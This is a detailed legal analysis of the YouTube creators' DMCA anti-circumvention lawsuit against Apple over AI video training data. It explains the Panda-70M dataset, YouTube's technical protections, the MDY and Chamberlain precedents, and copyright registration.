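# The anti-circumvention claim in the YouTube creators' AI training lawsuit against Apple

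## The lawsuit and the statute it relies on

*Ted Entertainment, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* is a proposed class action in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. Three owners of YouTube channels allege that Apple bypassed YouTube's technical protections to download millions of videos, including theirs, and used them to train an artificial intelligence model that generates video from text. They sued under section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law, rather than for copyright infringement, the usual claim when a company trains a model on other people's work. Section 1201(a) makes it unlawful to bypass a technical barrier that protects a copyrighted work, whatever someone does with the work afterwards. On 9 October 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the claim proceed. No court has yet decided whether Apple did what the channel owners allege.

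### The plaintiffs and the dataset

Ted Entertainment, a California company owned by Ethan and Hila Klein, runs the channels h3h3 Productions and H3 Podcast Highlights. Ted Entertainment's *Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, which opened the case, puts the company's output at more than 5,800 videos with over 4 billion views. The other two plaintiffs make golf videos. Matt Fisher's channel, MrShortGame Golf, has over 500,000 subscribers, and Golfholics, Inc. has over 130,000. All three want to represent every creator or rights-holder in the United States whose video files Apple took from YouTube in the same way. AppleInsider noted when the suit began that Ted Entertainment had already made similar accusations of scraping (automated bulk collection) against ByteDance, Meta and Nvidia.

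The plaintiffs' evidence so far is a research paper in which Apple's own researchers report using Panda-70M; none of the plaintiffs claims to have seen Apple download anything. *STIV* (Lin, Liu et al., 2024), by a team from Apple and the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a model that generates video from a written prompt, or from a prompt and a starting image. The plaintiffs refer to the model by their own name, "Apple AI Video." Its largest version has 8.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers wrote that their data sources "include Panda-70M" along with an internal collection of 42 million videos. They also demonstrated their filtering method on Panda-70M, cutting it down to a subset they named Panda-30M and then to a smaller, higher-quality one, and they fine-tuned their models on 20,000 videos from Panda-70M.

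Panda-70M is a dataset that researchers at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, published in 2024. By the count in the complaint it covers about 70.8 million clips from 3,098,462 YouTube videos, or roughly 23 clips per video. It contains no footage. Each entry identifies a video by its link and a clip by its timestamps, so the dataset works as an index, and anyone who wants to train on it has to get the videos somewhere else. The plaintiffs found their own work in that index:

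| Plaintiff | Videos listed in Panda-70M |
|---|---|
| Ted Entertainment | 438 (155 from h3h3 Productions, 283 from H3 Podcast Highlights) |
| Matt Fisher | 8 |
| Golfholics | 62 |

The plaintiffs infer the circumvention from Apple's training on Panda-70M. They argue that because the dataset holds only pointers to videos, Apple must have fetched the videos from YouTube, and that it could not have fetched so many without defeating YouTube's protections. The complaint names five of these protections, including a scrambled file address and tests that distinguish people from bots.

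The first part of this inference is fairly strong. Lin and colleagues sorted clips by how much they moved and how good they looked, so someone must have had the footage and not just a list of links. The later part is weaker, because the researchers describe cutting, filtering and captioning the videos but do not explain how they got them. The plaintiffs make their allegations about the download "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the pleader believes but cannot vouch for first-hand. They allege that Apple used a program called yt-dlp, or a similar one, and rotated its IP addresses to avoid being blocked. Apple may also have got its copies from someone else who had downloaded them earlier. The complaint allows for some version of this by alleging that Apple acted "directly and through agents, contractors, and affiliates".

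The paper also does not show whether any of the 508 listed videos passed the filtering and entered the training data. This matters less here than it would in an infringement case about training, because any circumvention prohibited by section 1201(a) would have happened when the videos were downloaded.

Snap released the dataset for non-commercial research only. The plaintiffs consider that restriction irrelevant because, in their view, Snap had no rights in the videos to grant or withhold.

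### What section 1201 forbids

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to do certain things with it, such as copy or distribute it. Infringement means doing one of those things without permission. Under the US rule of fair use, some unlicensed uses, such as quotation in a review, are not infringement. Circumvention, a different kind of act, means defeating any technological measure that protects a copyrighted work (often shortened to "TPM" in court papers) without the copyright owner's authority.

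US copyright law had no general rule against circumvention until 1998, when Congress added one because it had concluded that two new international treaties required it. In its brief, Apple (2026) quotes a House committee that at the time compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book.

Under the central ban, section 1201(a)(1)(A), no one may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" protected by copyright. The ban's scope depends mostly on the meaning of "circumvent a technological measure" and "effectively controls access to a work", which Congress defined in section 1201(a)(3).

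Paragraph (A) of the definitions says that to circumvent is to descramble a scrambled work, to decrypt an encrypted one, or otherwise to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair a measure, in each case without the owner's authority. Descrambling and decrypting are specific acts, but the verbs that follow are much broader. Much of the dispute is about how broadly to read "avoid" and "bypass".

Under paragraph (B), a measure "effectively controls access" if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password on a subscription archive is an easy example because subscribers must enter it, with the owner's authorization, to read anything. A public YouTube video is a harder case because viewers don't knowingly supply anything, although the player software may supply a great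 deal.

The plaintiffs must prove that their videos are copyrighted, that a technological measure effectively controlled access to them, and that Apple circumvented the measure without the copyright owner's authority. They do not have to prove that Apple copied the videos or used them for training.

Section 1201(b) covers a second kind of protection, the copy control, which limits what a person can do with a work they have already reached, such as saving a permanent copy. Apple's lawyers prefer the term "use control". An access control is a measure that a person must satisfy before reaching the work. As the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) explained in *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc*, a summary of another dispute over YouTube's protections, Congress banned tools for defeating either kind of control but banned the act itself only for access controls.

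| | Defeating the measure | Dealing in tools to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Unlawful: section 1201(a)(1)(A) | Unlawful: section 1201(a)(2) |
| Copy control | Not unlawful under section 1201 | Unlawful: section 1201(b)(1) |

The plaintiffs are suing Apple for the act of circumvention, not for selling or distributing tools, so their whole claim falls in the top left cell of the table. If YouTube's measures control only copying, section 1201 gives the creators no claim against Apple, no matter how many videos it downloaded or how it did so. But a measure can control both access and copying, which is one reason that labeling it a copy control does not by itself decide the case.

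### From the complaint to the October ruling

The plaintiffs filed their complaint on 3 April 2026, with a single claim under section 1201(a). AppleInsider described the suit as one over "allegations of copyright infringement". The mistake is understandable, because the plaintiffs wrote of Apple's "massive and ongoing infringement" and asked the court to order Apple to stop infringing, even though they had not pleaded infringement.

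Apple challenged that mismatch, among other things, in its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss or Strike* (2026), filed on 1 July. It asked the judge to dismiss the case or, failing that, to strike the request for an injunction against infringement. Apple mainly argued that YouTube's measures are copy controls and so fall outside section 1201(a). Defendants in other lawsuits over YouTube videos were making the same argument, according to *Apple, now represented by Dale Cendali, asks court to dismiss DMCA claim* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

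The judge did not have to rule on that first motion because the plaintiffs replaced the original complaint with an amended one on 14 July, more than three weeks before the scheduled hearing. They kept the single claim, changed the relief they sought and put more emphasis on the difference between watching a video and obtaining it. They now alleged that YouTube gives the public "one narrow form of access", streaming through its own player, and never releases the underlying file.

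Apple moved to dismiss again on 28 July. This time it asked for dismissal with prejudice, which would have barred the plaintiffs from trying a third version. Each of its three arguments attacks a different piece of the statutory text:

- YouTube's measures do not control "access", because any member of the public can already watch the videos.
- The measures do not "require" anything "in the ordinary course" of their operation, because an ordinary viewer never has to deal with them.
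- Apple did not "circumvent" anything even on the plaintiffs' own story, because a company that uses valid links and valid credentials has complied with a measure or ignored it, and has not broken it.

The creators replied on 24 August in Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Apple’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The hearing was scheduled for 1 October. Judge Seeborg ruled for the creators on 9 October, as Wendy Davis reported in MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).

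Apple would ordinarily next file an answer, which admits or denies each allegation. The federal rules normally allow 14 days for this after a judge denies a motion to dismiss, though parties often agree on more. Apple would need permission to appeal the ruling now because the case is still going on. No answer, trial schedule or request for an early appeal appears in news coverage up to early December 2026, although reporters seldom write about the first two.

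### What a motion to dismiss tests

Apple's motion to dismiss relies on Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows a court to end a case when the complaint states no valid claim. A complaint can fail because the law does not recognize its theory, or because it alleges too few facts to fit a theory that the law does recognize. The judge must accept the factual allegations as true and read them in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs. No witnesses testify at this stage, and Apple cannot yet prove that it obtained the videos in some other way.

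For the purposes of the motion, the judge must treat the complaint's factual allegations as true but may disregard its legal conclusions. The bare statement that Apple "circumvented" YouTube's measures is a legal conclusion. The statement that Apple switched from one internet address to another to continue downloading after YouTube blocked the first is a factual allegation. Apple relied on this distinction in July when it argued that the amended complaint uses the word "circumvention" without facts to support it.

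In the October ruling, one district judge concluded that the allegations in the amended complaint, if true, could amount to a violation of section 1201(a). The judge did not decide whether Apple did what the plaintiffs allege. The evidence on that question will come from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. The plaintiffs acknowledged in April that they need it, writing that the details of the infrastructure behind the alleged downloads "will be the subject of discovery". Apple can deny the allegations and raise its three arguments again at summary judgment, when the judge would assess them against evidence of how YouTube's systems work and what Apple's engineers did.

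## How YouTube delivers a video and what guards it

Apple's three arguments all depend on what happens between a viewer's click on a YouTube link and the first frame of the video. The only detailed account of this in the case so far comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, who rewrote it after reading Apple's first motion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's blog post *Ted Entertainment files 1st amended complaint v. Apple to add more allegations* (2026) describes the new version as an attempt to "beef up" the allegations about access controls. Network researchers have also studied how YouTube streams video, for reasons unrelated to copyright, and their work confirms parts of the plaintiffs' account.

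### One ordinary playback

Every YouTube video has a page address, the link people share, which contains an 11-character ID for the video. A browser that opens the link first gets a web page, the code for YouTube's player, and some data the player needs to find the footage.

*MSPlayer* (Chen, Towsley and Khalili, 2014) describes the steps that follow. Its experimental player fetched YouTube videos over Wi-Fi and a mobile network at the same time, through Google's interface for outside developers. One server answered the first request with the video's title, the available formats, the names of the separate servers that held the video, and a temporary credential called an access token. The player combined these into a second address, contacted one of the video servers and asked for the video in pieces. The plaintiffs call this second address, which viewers never see, the "file URL".

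YouTube usually stores a video as more than one file. In October 2013 it introduced adaptive streaming, in which the server keeps several versions of a video at different qualities and the player switches between them as the connection speed changes. The new format also put picture and sound in separate files, according to *Characterizing Internet Video for Large-scale Active Measurements* (2014). *YouTube over Google's QUIC vs Internet Middleboxes* (2022) explains that each request from the player specifies the next segment and a code for the version to send. YouTube also uses information from the browser to avoid resolutions that the device cannot play smoothly, according to *How YouTube improved video performance with the Media Capabilities API*, a case study on web.dev, a Google site for web developers.

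The plaintiffs emphasize that video arrives in segments, writing in Ted Entertainment's original complaint that YouTube "doesn't just hand over a video file" but sends pieces that only its own system may put together. Segments are a weaker protection than this suggests. Of the ten platforms in *Understanding video streaming algorithms in the wild* (2020), only YouTube did not deliver video in fixed chunks. Its player could request any range of bytes. A segment of a YouTube video is therefore a slice of a stored file, and anyone who keeps all the slices and puts them in order has the file. The plaintiffs do not count segmentation among their five measures.

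The player keeps arriving slices in a buffer, a small reserve of video waiting to be shown, and requests more when the reserve runs low. Chen and colleagues set their player to refill the buffer whenever less than 10 seconds of video remained. In the amended complaint, which Ted Entertainment's August brief quotes, the plaintiffs allege that the player's segments are "discarded after playback" and that the viewer's device never holds the assembled work in a form the viewer could open or copy. Apple replies that the viewer still receives the entire work in sequence, much as a radio listener hears a whole song. Both descriptions can be true, because someone who watches to the end has received every part of the video, although the device may never have held more than a short stretch at once.

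Streaming and downloading differ largely in what the receiving software, or client, does with the data. *Operational Considerations for Streaming Media*, a document from the IETF, which sets many internet standards, defines streaming as the client consuming segments while the server is still sending them. If the client saves the file first and plays it afterwards, that is "download and play". YouTube sells a version of this to Premium subscribers, who can save videos for offline viewing. According to the original complaint, the saved videos stay inside the YouTube app, play only for a limited time and cannot be moved to another device.

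A video server has little way to detect whether the software receiving a segment will keep it or discard it. But it can examine the request, and the five measures in the complaint do this in different ways.

### The five measures

YouTube built and runs all five measures. The plaintiffs installed none of their own, but say that by uploading their videos they authorized and instructed YouTube to protect them. Ted Entertainment's first complaint against ByteDance referred generally to streaming-only delivery, usage limits and "access controls". The company named five separate measures only after ByteDance moved to dismiss, as the blog reported in *Video creator Ted Entertainment now alleges YouTube videos have not just 1* (2026). Lawyers therefore selected the five from a larger system, with the wording of section 1201(a) in mind.

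According to the plaintiffs, the measures work like this:

| Measure | What it checks | When it runs | Who meets it | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling cipher | Whether the software has correctly transformed a scrambled value | Before the server delivers the file | Every viewer, through the player | The server does not deliver the file |
| Session-bound link | Whether the link is still current and belongs to this session | When the player requests video data | Every viewer, through the player | The server rejects the link and the player needs a new one |
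| Proof-of-origin token | Whether the request comes from YouTube's own player | Before the server sends video segments | Every viewer, through the player | The server denies the request or degrades the service |
| IP blocking and rate limits | How many requests come from one internet address, and how often | At the start of every request, with continued monitoring | Everyone, but only heavy or abusive traffic has consequences | YouTube slows or denies requests, or blocks the address |
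| CAPTCHA challenge | Whether a person is present | When traffic looks automated or suspicious | Mainly suspicious traffic | No further video data until someone completes the test |

Apple calls the first three measures on the list "Playback Connectors", because they connect the player to the stored files, and the last two "Automation Detectors".

The rolling cipher scrambles a signature, a string of characters that goes with the request for the video file. The player code that arrives with the web page contains the routine for unscrambling it, which YouTube changes periodically without the viewer noticing. Because YouTube sends this routine to every browser that plays a video, the cipher cannot keep the signature secret from the viewer's computer. It can only establish that the requesting software has run YouTube's routine or one that gives the same result.

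Independent evidence indicates that the cipher existed long before this lawsuit. Chen and colleagues noted that as of July 2014 YouTube was encoding the signatures of "copyrighted" videos, and that a player had to fetch the video's web page to get the decoder. This suggests that other videos did not need this step at the time. The plaintiffs now allege that the cipher operates "for every playback of every video by every requestor". If YouTube still exempts some videos, the plaintiffs would need to show that theirs were not among them.

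A session-bound link carries an expiry time and details identifying the client, so a link that works in one person's browser in the morning should fail on someone else's computer the next day. This part of the complaint also fits the older research. The token that Chen and colleagues described was valid for an hour, and YouTube's server returned it together with the user's own internet address. Apple does not dispute that the links expire, but it points out that, by the plaintiffs' own account, software can renew them and the links then work as intended.

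The plaintiffs are less consistent about proof-of-origin tokens, which YouTube's player generates during playback and the server validates before it sends any video. In Ted Entertainment's original complaint, the plaintiffs wrote that the server denies or degrades requests with forged or "replayed" (reused) tokens, but in the next paragraph they wrote that automated tools can obtain files by reusing credentials outside the player. Apple cites a similar passage in the amended complaint. Both statements may be true if YouTube catches some reused tokens and misses others, but a token that works for a second program is weaker proof of where a request came from. Only YouTube's records are likely to show how often its servers accept such tokens.

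IP blocking refuses requests based on the internet address (IP address) they come from. The original complaint described a system that monitors for excessive traffic and then reacts. In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs added that YouTube checks the address at the start of every request, before it serves any content. This change helps them argue that the measure operates "in the ordinary course", as the statute requires. Apple emphasizes that a blocked user can return from a different address and watch as before.

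CAPTCHA challenges are puzzles that ask a visitor to pick out objects in grainy pictures. Of the five measures, only these challenges require a viewer to do anything knowingly, and most viewers will rarely get one. Even a large scraping operation might not get one. The plaintiffs themselves allege that an operation can avoid the challenges by spreading its requests over many addresses.

Panda-70M is so large that someone downloading all of it would plausibly have run into these last two measures. The paper introducing the dataset appeared on 29 February 2024 and Apple's paper on 10 December. Anyone who fetched all 3,098,462 source videos between those dates would have averaged nearly 11,000 a day. Apple may have fetched fewer, or got its copies from someone else. The plaintiffs also do not specify YouTube's thresholds, so it is unclear whether that rate would have exceeded them.

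The plaintiffs allege that the measures were in place at all relevant times, but they are describing YouTube as it works in 2026, and YouTube changes its systems often. For each measure, they will need evidence of what YouTube's servers required when Apple allegedly downloaded the videos.

### Encrypting a file and encrypting its address

The plaintiffs allege that YouTube scrambles part of what a player needs to request a video file, and that its servers refuse requests without the right credentials. They do not allege that the video itself is encrypted like the film on a commercial DVD, which will not play if copied without the key. Nothing in the complaint suggests that a further lock prevents other software from playing the video once a server has sent the data.

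YouTube encrypts its connections, as most websites do, and Chen and colleagues saw it moving to secure connections in 2014. This encryption stops outsiders from reading the data on its way to the viewer, but it does not restrict the viewer, whose browser decrypts the data on arrival. It is not one of the five measures.

Apple relies heavily on the fact that the video itself is not encrypted. It argues that the rolling cipher applies only to the video's location, and that YouTube's measures "work like maps" showing where to find the files. Ted Entertainment answers that the file address is the only way to reach the work on YouTube's servers, and that a lock on a door controls access to a room even if the contents are not locked up.

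Neither comparison quite fits, partly because the plaintiffs describe the cipher in two ways. In one paragraph of the original complaint, they say the player must transform a scrambled "signature parameter." In the next, they say YouTube encrypts the file URL itself. An encrypted URL would hide the file's location, and decrypting it would indeed be like reading a map. With a scrambled signature, the player may know which server to contact, but the server will not respond until the signature is correct.

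Research by Chen and colleagues supports the second description. They found that YouTube returned the names of the video servers in its ordinary reply, but players needed the decoded signature to contact those servers. If the system still worked that way when Apple allegedly used it, the map comparison leaves out the server's check. Apple's narrower point would still be correct, though. The signature is not the work itself, so the plaintiffs would have to rely on the broader verbs in the definition of circumvention rather than on descrambling or decrypting.

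### Whether the files sit in the open

Apple says the files are unencrypted. It also reads the amended complaint as describing files at fixed addresses on the public internet, which anyone with a connection can reach. On this reading, YouTube's player reaches a file indirectly, through temporary links and tokens, but a person who had the fixed address could skip the player and download the video without decrypting anything.

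Apple cites paragraph 59 of the amended complaint for this. But in that paragraph, as quoted in Ted Entertainment's brief, the plaintiffs allege that no video file is ever available at a "static, unsigned, publicly accessible location" and that every request for file data must carry valid, unexpired and cryptographically signed values. Apple uses its own word, outside the quotation marks, when it calls the file URL "static".

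Apple has some support in the plaintiffs' statement that YouTube issues its temporary links "after a valid media URL is generated", which suggests there are two addresses, one lasting and one temporary. But the plaintiffs may only mean that the player completes one address in stages. On a motion to dismiss, the express denial in paragraph 59 outweighs an inference from loose wording elsewhere.

The technical evidence also favors the plaintiffs on this point. In the system that Chen and colleagues studied, the player had to build each file address from a server name and a token that lasted an hour, so knowing where a file was stored was not enough to get it. More recent notes for developers of unofficial YouTube software, Priveetee's *SABR* and *The origins of SABR*, report that for a growing number of videos YouTube no longer gives out a usable plain file address. The player instead keeps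 a session open with the server and receives the video in small pieces. These sources make a fixed public address in 2024 unlikely, but they don't rule it out, because they describe the system as it was a decade before the alleged downloads and as it has become more recently.

The links in Panda-70M are almost certainly page addresses rather than file URLs, because file URLs expire and would have been useless to the researchers for whom Snap published the list. Apple suggests that a user might get a file URL "from a dataset", and that the plaintiffs accuse it of simply going to the locations listed in Panda-70M. But a link to a page takes a user only to the start of the playback sequence, and the user must still obtain the footage.

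A single download of a video is enough to cut all its clips, so the full dataset would require about 3.1 million downloads rather than one for each of its 70.8 million clips. In Ted Entertainment's original complaint, however, the plaintiffs allege that each clip requires its own access to the source video.

The plaintiffs accept that a program other than YouTube's player can produce a valid request, and that the server will then send it the video. They call such a program a "bootleg key", while Apple says a valid request complies with YouTube's measures. Apple's case does not depend on whether the files have fixed addresses or ones that expire within the hour.

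## Circumvention as a wrong separate from infringement

A person who downloads a YouTube video with a "bootleg key" may commit circumvention by getting past YouTube's measures and infringement by saving a copy. The creators have sued Apple only for circumvention, so their claim depends on circumvention being unlawful in itself, not just as a step toward infringement. US appeals courts have disagreed on whether it is.

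### The two claims compared

Before the DMCA, as Duke Law's *Casebook Chapter Fifteen* explains, copyright law reserved certain uses of a work to its owner but did not regulate access to it. The reserved uses are copying the work, distributing it, performing or displaying it in public, and making new works based on it. Reading and watching are not on the list. Someone who sneaks into a cinema without a ticket may be trespassing but does not infringe the film's copyright. Section 1201(a) added a claim for getting past a digital barrier, and its elements are different:

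| | Infringement | Circumvention under section 1201(a) |
|---|---|---|
| What the law forbids | Using a work, without permission, in a way that copyright reserves to the owner | Getting past an access control without the owner's authority |
| What the plaintiff must prove | Ownership of a valid copyright, and copying or another reserved use of original material | A copyrighted work, a measure that effectively controls access to it, and circumvention of that measure |
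| Who may sue | The owner of the exclusive right at stake | "Any person injured by a violation" |
| Registration before suing | Necessary for US works (section 411) | Probably unnecessary |
| Effect of registering late | Usually no statutory damages or attorney's fees (section 412) | No equivalent rule in the statute |
| Later use of the work | May be a further infringement, and affects fair use | Not an element |

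Section 1203(a) lets "any person injured" by circumvention sue. That wording helps the creators because it does not require a plaintiff to have installed the measure that was circumvented. YouTube installed all the measures at issue here and is not a party. In its August brief, Ted Entertainment cites a similar lawsuit, in which Reddit sued the data company SerpApi over a measure that Google uses on its search pages.

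### MDY v. Blizzard

The leading case for a California court is the Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Blizzard runs the online game World of Warcraft, and MDY sold Glider, a program that played the game automatically. Blizzard's terms of use prohibited such bots, and it used its Warden software to try to detect them and keep them off the game's servers. Blizzard accused MDY of contributing to players' copyright infringement and of dealing in a circumvention tool.

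MDY won on infringement. The judges held that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright, because the program neither copied nor altered the game's software. They reasoned that a breach of license terms is infringement only if it involves one of the uses that copyright reserves to the owner. Otherwise, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by banning it in the terms of use.

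MDY nevertheless lost under section 1201(a)(2), the ban on tools for defeating access controls, because Glider got its users past Warden and into the live game. The court could reach that result only by treating circumvention as a wrong separate from infringement. The judges interpreted section 1201(a) as a whole, so their reasoning covers the act of circumvention, which the creators allege, as well as the tools.

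They relied mainly on four differences between section 1201(a) and section 1201(b):

- Section 1201(b) concerns measures that protect "a right of a copyright owner", which points to the traditional exclusive rights. Section 1201(a) concerns access to "a work protected under this title" and does not mention those rights.
- The definition of circumvention in section 1201(a) begins with descrambling and decrypting. A person can do either just to watch something, without copying it. Congress left both examples out of the corresponding definition in section 1201(b).
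- Congress banned the act of circumvention only for access controls. A Senate committee explained that defeating a copy control needed no new ban, because copyright law already prohibited the infringement that would follow. Defeating an access control had never been unlawful before.
- Under section 1201(a), the Library of Congress can exempt groups of users every three years if the ban would harm their "noninfringing uses" of certain works. Section 1201(b) has no such procedure.

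The exemption procedure is probably the best evidence for the court's reading. If section 1201(a) prohibited only circumvention that led to infringement, people with noninfringing uses would not need an exemption.

The legislative history also supports the Ninth Circuit. The Senate committee said that defeating a password that controls access to a work would violate the new law, and compared this to breaking into a house with burglary tools. The judges added that a person who bypasses a password just to read something has not infringed any exclusive right. They also cited a House committee's proposal to move the anti-circumvention rules out of the copyright title because, the committee said, they had "little, if anything, to do with copyright law". The proposal is weaker evidence, because Congress did not adopt it.

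Congress also wanted copyright owners to feel safe offering works online on limited terms, such as pay-per-view, where a customer in effect borrows the work. In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit concluded that requiring a link to infringement would deprive owners of a way to make sure they are paid for non-infringing access, including access in return for "indirect payment". YouTube's advertising is a form of indirect payment, and the creators rely on this part of the opinion. But it helps them only if YouTube's measures control access, a question the court had no reason to consider.

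### Chamberlain and the nexus requirement

Six years earlier, the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that specializes in patents, had reached the opposite conclusion in *Chamberlain v. Skylink*. Chamberlain sold garage door openers with a "rolling code", a radio signal that changed with each use so that a burglar could not record and replay it. Skylink sold a universal remote that worked with them. Chamberlain argued that the remote bypassed the rolling code and gained access to the copyrighted software inside the opener. According to Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Addresses Controversial Issue in DMCA*, Chamberlain did not sue for copyright infringement, because Skylink had not copied anything.

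The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink. Kerr's *Federal Circuit on the DMCA* quotes the central holding, known as the nexus requirement, that section 1201 prohibits only forms of access with a "reasonable relationship" to the protections that copyright law otherwise provides. According to Patently-O's *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004), the judges reasoned that Congress had created new grounds of liability, not a new property right for copyright owners, and that a plaintiff must connect this liability to an existing right.

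Much of the court's reasoning concerned the power a free-standing right would give manufacturers. According to Mondaq's *Circumvention Provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, the judges feared that a company could put one copyrighted sentence in a product, wrap it in trivial encryption, and use the DMCA to keep out rival makers of spare parts. They also thought it absurd that someone who disabled a burglar alarm might violate copyright law because there were books in the house. They worried that copyright owners could block entirely fair uses, or deny the public any access at all, and that the Constitution might not let Congress grant them that power.

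The Federal Circuit also relied on the statute's text. Section 1201(c)(1), as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, provides that nothing in section 1201 affects "rights, remedies, limitations, or defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use". The court reasoned that liability for access alone, regardless of the rest of copyright law, would plainly affect those rights and limitations.

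The Ninth Circuit answered that under a separate right, a person accused of infringement still has every defense to infringement. It considered the fears about burglar alarms and public access overstated, and noted that the Library of Congress can grant exemptions and Congress can amend the law. It left the question of monopolies open because Blizzard was not trying to shut out a competing game. This part of the answer is less satisfying, since the risk to makers of spare parts was the main concern in *Chamberlain*. But a court can deal with that risk through antitrust law, as the Ninth Circuit suggested, without adding a requirement to section 1201(a) that Congress did not write.

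Judge Seeborg must follow *MDY*, not *Chamberlain*, because the Ninth Circuit hears appeals from his court. The Federal Circuit heard *Chamberlain* only because the plaintiff had also alleged patent infringement, and its copyright rulings do not bind the regional appeals courts. The Fifth Circuit adopted the nexus requirement in 2010 but withdrew that opinion and decided the case on other grounds.

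Even a nexus requirement might not have protected Apple. In *Chamberlain*, the Federal Circuit wrote that people who use circumvention devices may be liable under section 1201(a)(1) "whether they infringe or not", and that those who sell devices are liable only if the devices facilitate infringement. This is hard to reconcile with the broader holding that Kerr quotes, and Jenner & Block read the decision as protecting the act of circumvention as well. Besides, the creators allege that Apple used circumvention to make copies, which obviously connects it to infringement. With a nexus requirement, though, Apple could have argued that the copying was fair use and therefore not infringement.

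Apple does not cite *Chamberlain* in either of its motions. It accepts *MDY* and tries to use it against the creators, arguing that if section 1201(a) is independent of infringement, courts should read it narrowly and exclude any measure that lets people reach a work but restricts copying. The premise is sound, but the conclusion does not follow. *MDY* establishes that a circumvention claim does not need infringement, which does not mean that the claim fails when a defendant has also made copies. The judges also expressly accepted that one measure can both control access and protect against infringement.

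### Three ways the claims can come apart

Suppose a reader gets past the password on a newspaper's archive, reads one article and saves nothing. This is circumvention, and is close to the Senate committee's example, but it is not infringement on the Ninth Circuit's account, because reading is not a use reserved to the copyright owner. The newspaper might argue that the reader's computer made a temporary copy to display the article, but the circumvention claim does not require a copy.

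A viewer who plays a public YouTube video in an ordinary browser and films the screen with a phone has copied the video without permission, so the owner has an infringement claim unless the copying is fair use. The owner has no circumvention claim, because the viewer reached the video in the way YouTube allows. This would be true even if the viewer had defeated a measure that only prevented copying, because Congress did not ban defeating such a measure. According to a House report that Apple quotes, the ban does not cover what people do after obtaining "authorized access to a copy of a work", even if they then defeat further measures.

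In a third scenario, a company breaks through a genuine access control, saves a video, and deletes it before training any model. The owner has a circumvention claim, because the violation was complete when the company got past the control. The owner also has an infringement claim over the downloaded copy, again subject to fair use. Ted Entertainment cites *Disney v. VidAngel*, a 2017 case about a company that decrypted movie discs. The Ninth Circuit held that a defendant who decrypts a work and then reproduces it is liable for both wrongs. Deleting the video might affect the fair use defense or what a court orders the company to do, but it would not undo either act.

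The creators accuse Apple of bypassing YouTube's technical measures and keeping copies of the videos. Apple answers that their allegations describe something closer to copying without circumvention, because the public could already watch the videos. In their brief, the creators go further and argue that Apple would be liable even if it had only streamed the videos outside YouTube's player and kept no copies. That would be circumvention without copying, provided a court agrees that YouTube's measures resemble a password.

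### Registration

Copyright protects an original video as soon as someone records it. Registration is a separate step that requires an application to the US Copyright Office and a fee. Under section 411(a), the owner of a US work generally cannot sue for infringement before registering it. In 2019, the Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* that the owner must wait to sue until the Office has acted on the application.

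Late registration also limits what an owner can recover. Under section 412, an owner who registers more than three months after publication generally cannot recover attorney's fees or statutory damages (sums a court awards without proof of actual loss) for infringement that began before registration. An owner who registered an old video today could sue over a download in 2024, but would have to prove their own losses or the infringer's profits from it. For one video among millions, that amount might not cover a lawyer's fees.

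These rules matter to YouTube creators because they rarely register their videos. A channel may publish several videos a week, YouTube does not ask for registration, and most videos earn little after the first few days. The Copyright Office set its standard fee at $65 in 2020. At $65 per video, Ted Entertainment would pay about $28,500 to register its 438 videos listed in Panda-70M, and about $377,000 to register its catalog of 5,800.

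Courts have held that some DMCA claims do not require copyright registration. Likelihood of Confusion's *Copyright registration still not everything* quotes a 2019 ruling that the registration rule, section 411(a), covers only a "civil action for infringement" and that a DMCA claim is not one. Internet Cases describes another ruling that refused to dismiss a claim even though the plaintiff admitted having no registration. Both rulings concern section 1202 of the DMCA, which protects information such as an author's name on a photograph.

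The same reasoning should apply to section 1201. Plaintiffs sue under section 1203(a) for violations of section 1201 or 1202, and section 411(a) refers only to infringement. *MDY* strengthens the argument, because a suit to enforce a right distinct from infringement is hard to describe as an "action for infringement". A New York decision by Buchwald (2004), a federal district judge, is consistent with this. She held that a company's infringement claim was barred because its registration did not cover the work at issue. She rejected its DMCA claim for a different reason, which was that the defendant had not violated the DMCA.

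None of these trial court rulings binds Judge Seeborg, and Apple could raise the issue later. But Apple did not list registration among its grounds for dismissal in either motion, which suggests that its lawyers thought the argument was weak. Registration could still help the creators, because a certificate obtained within five years of publication would normally count as evidence that a video is copyrighted. A creator without one has to prove copyright in other ways.

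### Why the creators did not plead infringement

The creators do not explain in their brief why they left out infringement, but registration is probably one reason, particularly because they want to represent everyone in the United States whose videos Apple took. An infringement case on that scale would first have to separate registered videos from unregistered ones, which would probably exclude most creators.

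Fair use is another likely reason, since companies that train AI models on other people's work usually raise it as a defense. A third likely reason is evidence, because a circumvention claim covers only what Apple did up to and including the download, so the creators do not have to prove anything about the model or its training data.

Pleading only circumvention also carries a serious risk. A creator who pleads both claims can lose on circumvention and still recover for unauthorized copying. These creators have no infringement claim to fall back on if a court decides that YouTube's measures control only copying. They could ask to add one for any videos they have registered, but their time is limited because copyright claims generally expire after three years and Apple's researchers published their paper in December 2024.

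### Apple and the word "infringement"

The creators' lawyers did not keep circumvention and infringement separate in the original complaint, and Apple has used this against them. In its first motion, Apple (2026) listed 55 paragraphs that accuse it of downloading, copying, infringing or training, and objected that the creators had defined their proposed class partly by infringement. It also asked the court to strike the requested injunction against infringement, arguing that section 1203 of the DMCA provides remedies for a "violation", while "infringement" has its own provision in section 501.

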